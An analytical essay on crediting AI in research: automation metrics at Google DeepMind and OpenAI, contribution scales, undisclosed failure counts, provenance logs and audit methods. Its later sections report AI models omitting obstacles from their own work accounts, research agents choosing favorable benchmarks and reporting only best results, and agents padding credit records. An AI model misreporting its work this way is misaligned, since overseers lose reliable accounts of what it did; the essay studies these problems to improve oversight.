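Giving AI too little credit creates a different danger. If a team describes its experiments as "AI-assisted" when an agent planned and ran them, outsiders will assume that a person exercised judgment, and they may not look for errors that person should have caught. Researchers often have reasons to understate what AI did, while companies that sell AI have reasons to overstate it. The understatements and overstatements don't cancel out, because overseers encounter them in different places.

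Attribution matters most in AI research itself, where systems that build their successors could advance faster than people can check them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data come mainly from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research companies have automated. They propose that companies and outside groups track other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

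Controlled tests avoid some of the confusion about credit. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents worked independently, so Owen and Bye knew what they had contributed. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", though they tested only one technique.

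### Writing, steering and approving

Google DeepMind reported on the automation of its own research in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that humans remained involved even where AI had automated some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

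These figures are compatible because writing code and steering it are different contributions. If an engineer asks an agent to fix a fault, rejects its first attempt and accepts its second, the engineer steered the work even though the AI wrote every line. For Google as a whole, The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that people review the AI-generated code, and that AI's share of new code was 25% in October 2024.

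Suppose, for illustration, that AI wrote 75 of every 100 code changes at DeepMind, and that 88 of the 100 needed a person to steer or contribute. At least 63 changes must then have involved both. The AI's share is 75% if we count every change it wrote, but 12% if we count only those it made without a person. If approving a change also counts as contributing, and people approve every change, the AI's share by the second measure is 0%.

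Overseers should care most about the 12%, but that number is informative only if steering involves judgment. An engineer who corrects an agent's plan and one who just types "continue" could both count as steering. A company should therefore publish its definition with the figure, and say how often people reject or change what the agents propose. A very low rejection rate could mean that the agents are excellent or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. The company could find out which by planting known faults in the proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

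*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026) covered an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Here the term means AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next ones. Much may have changed since the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that did not speed up the whole research process. To tell which, outsiders would need figures from both dates that use the same definition.

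OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates inputs, such as the use of agents relative to the cost of human labor, from outputs, such as code changed and experiments run. This separation makes it harder to mistake heavy use of AI for faster progress.

### Three scales applied to one proof

Researchers have proposed several standard ways to describe what an AI system contributed. Caparelli Piochi names four levels (tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer) and matches each to a way of giving credit.

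*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng et al., 2026) presents Google DeepMind's scale for mathematics, which rates autonomy and significance separately. Work can be primarily human, a collaboration, or essentially autonomous. Its significance runs from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. Separate ratings are useful because a model can solve a trivial problem alone or contribute one small step to the proof of a major theorem.

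The Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT) lists tasks instead of giving an overall rating. Its developers explain in *GAIDeT*, a post on the research-policy blog Leiden Madtrics, that authors state the stage at which they used AI, such as idea generation or data analysis, and the role it played. An online tool then writes the declaration. In a 2025 interview with The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, the developers said a declaration makes clear that the AI was an instrument and not an autonomous author.

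The table applies each scale to OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, using what the company and the nine outside mathematicians said about it.

| Scale | How it would describe the disproof | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Caparelli Piochi's four levels | Autonomous discoverer, or collaborator if choosing the problem matters | How important the result is |
| Google DeepMind's two ratings | Essentially autonomous, with a significance of 3 or 4 | Who chose the problem, improved the write-up and checked the proof |
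| GAIDeT | AI used to generate the proof and help with the write-up | How important the result is, and how much people guided the AI within each task |

The scales differ on whether the model worked on its own. The model produced the argument in one shot, which fits DeepMind's top grade for autonomy. The label "autonomous discoverer" fits less well, because OpenAI's staff chose the collection of problems, whereas the system in Caparelli Piochi's example of independent work also generates its own hypothesis.

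Future Campus' *Research integrity demands an AI taxonomy* includes a sample GAIDeT declaration in which authors delegate tasks to AI "under full human oversight". OpenAI would have to change that wording for the unit distance proof to avoid misleading readers, because mathematicians checked the proof afterwards but nobody guided the argument as the model produced it. A stock phrase about oversight is weak evidence that anyone supervised the work. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough*, a reply to GAIDeT's developers, also questions whether being open about AI use is enough to make it responsible.

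For oversight, the best approach is probably to give each task on GAIDeT's list a DeepMind autonomy grade. The unit distance proof would then be graded essentially autonomous, the improved exposition a collaboration, and the outside checking primarily human. Significance should be rated only after specialists have compared the result with earlier work, because they changed their opinion of the non-sofic group's novelty after tracing its sources.

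### The missing denominator

None of these scales records how often the system failed. OpenAI said the computing for its August results cost about $2,000, which the programmer Simon Willison took to mean less than $2,000 for each proof rather than for all ten. Willison pointed out that the company had not disclosed "how many problems they spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution". The ten proofs are much weaker evidence of the system's ability if it failed on many other problems.

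| Problems tried, at $2,000 each | Share solved | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $2,000 |
| 100 | 10% | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $200,000 |

OpenAI's October release had 372 full or partial solutions from about 4,000 problems, a rate of roughly 9%. At that rate, the company would have tried about 108 problems to get the ten August results, at a cost of around $215,000. The true number could be quite different, because the August problems were probably harder and the October count includes partial solutions.

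Google DeepMind published a fuller count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). Feng and colleagues ran an AI system on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of the answers that passed the system's own checks. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the question Erdős had intended. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five that seemed new. The company could truthfully have reported only that its AI had solved five open Erdős problems, but an overseer learns much more from knowing that the system was run on 700 problems and that experts had to read 137 wrong answers.

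The number of attempts at each problem matters too. A model with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The 1% figure is relevant to someone who plans to use the model once, but the 63% figure matters more to a regulator worried about misuse, because a determined attacker can also try 100 times.

OpenAI reports success rates for some of its own research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A list of only the agents' best achievements would not have shown how much their success varied by type of task.

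Overseers also need to know how often people succeeded before AI. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that mathematical problems were clearly being solved faster, but found no easy way to build a reliable historical baseline. METR also collected records for seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the training of a small language model. AI had contributed to two of the seven, but none showed a clear change in the pace of improvement. Selective announcements distort these records less because everyone is trying to improve the same number.

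### What a provenance record would contain

A provenance record is a log of the prompts, sources, model outputs and human decisions that led to a result. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) argues that software should create the record automatically as the work proceeds, since nobody can document 10,000 overnight experiments afterwards. It should include the exact model version, the date of access, the settings and the random seeds, which other researchers would need to repeat the work. It should also link each conclusion to the evidence for it and name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

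Mo cites a study by Luo and colleagues, who examined two AI systems that carry out research and found several faults, such as choosing favorable benchmarks and reporting only the best results. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them.

Overseers need a provenance record to know how a result was produced, even when the evidence for it is good. For a theorem that Lean has checked, the record adds nothing to the proof's validity, but it shows whether the proof took one attempt or thousands, and whether a mathematician gave a hint. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the *context of discovery*, or how people come up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, or how they support it. Mo accepts this distinction and does not ask for AI systems' internal workings to be intelligible.

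Different readers need different amounts of detail, so it would make sense to divide the record into layers.

| Part of the record | Who would hold it | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, tasks given to AI, people responsible, number of problems and attempts | The journal or website that publishes the result | Anyone |
| Prompts, sources, failed attempts and human decisions | The researchers, with a hash deposited at a journal or archive | Referees and people with a specific complaint |
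| Complete agent logs and training data | The company that runs the model | An independent auditor or a regulator, under a duty of confidentiality |

The hash would reveal later changes to the record, but not whether the original was complete or accurate. Mo notes that no major journal requires authors to submit such logs, so most researchers have little reason to keep them.

### Secrecy, privacy and volume

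Companies can reasonably object that complete logs would reveal trade secrets. A recent safety test suggests a partial solution. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested a Google model in a secure enclave, a computing environment that keeps its contents confidential. Both parties approved the code in advance, and the hardware confirmed that the enclave was running it. Google's model weights and AVERI's unused test questions were then loaded into the enclave, and AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

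The same method might help with disputes like Andreas Thom's. A mathematician's drafts and a company's logs could go into an enclave, where a program would search for matches and report only what it found. Neither side would have to show the other its unpublished work. Finding matches would be harder than running a set of test questions, because the same idea can appear in different notation. An auditor would also have to confirm that the company had not left out any logs.

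Privacy is a more common problem for individual researchers, whose chats may contain patient data, remarks about colleagues or embarrassing early ideas. Mo acknowledges this, along with the extra storage and paperwork. Researchers could delete private material before depositing a record if they mark and explain each deletion, so that a referee can ask about it. Universities should also promise not to use the records to monitor how hard people work, because otherwise researchers will do their thinking in private accounts that leave no record.

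There is too much material for people to read all of it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need almost four years of full-time work to read them. Mo proposes automated checks for all results, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review only for high-stakes claims.

Random samples are good for estimating how often something happens. If people intervened in one message in every 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one intervention. But if a single message contained the hint that made the proof possible, the same sample would have only about a one in 900 chance of including it. An auditor looking for that message should start from the key step in the proof and search backward for its first appearance.

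### Gaming and records written by AI

Once records affect credit or regulation, some people will try to manipulate them. A company could make its success rate look better by logging only the attempts that worked. Clinical trials have had a similar problem, and since 2005 leading journals have required researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, which makes failed trials harder to hide. An AI company could likewise deposit a hash of the list of problems it plans to attempt before it starts, and reveal the list when it announces the results.

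The company could still make unrecorded attempts before choosing the list. An auditor could look for these by comparing the log with the company's computer use. If the logged attempts account for only half of the project's computation, the log is incomplete. This check would catch a large secret effort more easily than a small one, and it would not catch unrecorded human help, such as a mathematician's hint to a colleague.

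A record is also unreliable if the AI system writes it and leaves out what went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A reader who relied on a record with such an omission could believe that an agent had analyzed data it never opened. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, and the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so the finding doesn't show that they are less honest in general.

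The best safeguard is for the software around the agent to record its actions directly. When an agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist, the software can log the error whether or not the agent mentions it. Such a log shows what the agent did but not why. Mo warns that an AI system's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its answer, so overseers should use the explanation to help interpret the log, not to replace it. According to Willison, the model's accounts of how it found the August proofs draw on reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. Readers therefore can't check those accounts against the traces.

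### Automated fractional credit

Detailed records could also let software divide credit among everyone who contributed. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect research to pass through long chains of people and AI agents at different institutions. They argue that as hypotheses become almost free to generate, laboratory time and money will become the main constraint, and peer review and reputation may be too slow to allocate them among agents. They want a formal economy in which participants can price contributions, assign credit and track liability.

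The Shapley value is a standard formula for dividing a joint gain. If contributors joined a project one at a time, each would improve the result by an amount that could depend on who had already joined. A contributor's share is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining. If a proof needs both a user and an AI agent, whoever joins second completes it, so each gets half the credit.

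If the company divides its agent's job between two agents and the proof needs both, the user and the two agents each get a third. The company's share rises from one half to two thirds although it has contributed nothing more. With 99 necessary agents, it would get 99%. A rule could treat all of a company's agents as one contributor, but people would then argue about whether a university's ten researchers should also count as one.

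The formula also requires knowing what would have happened without each contributor. Twenty contributors can form more than a million combinations, and nobody can rerun a discovery for each one. Software would have to estimate the shares, probably from things that are easy to count, such as messages sent or code written. A colleague who suggested the decisive idea in conversation might get no credit, while agents trained to earn credit would have a reason to send more messages, making the record longer and less useful.

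Automatic division makes more sense for paying for computing or laboratory time than for scientific credit, because people can check those amounts against bills. A credit figure such as "83% AI" would look more precise than the evidence allows, and an overseer would learn more from reading that the model found the central construction and a mathematician simplified it. Journals that still want fractions should calculate them from a record that the contributors can no longer change. Contributors who know the formula in advance could still pad the record while they work, so auditors should check most closely the records used to decide who gets paid or promoted.
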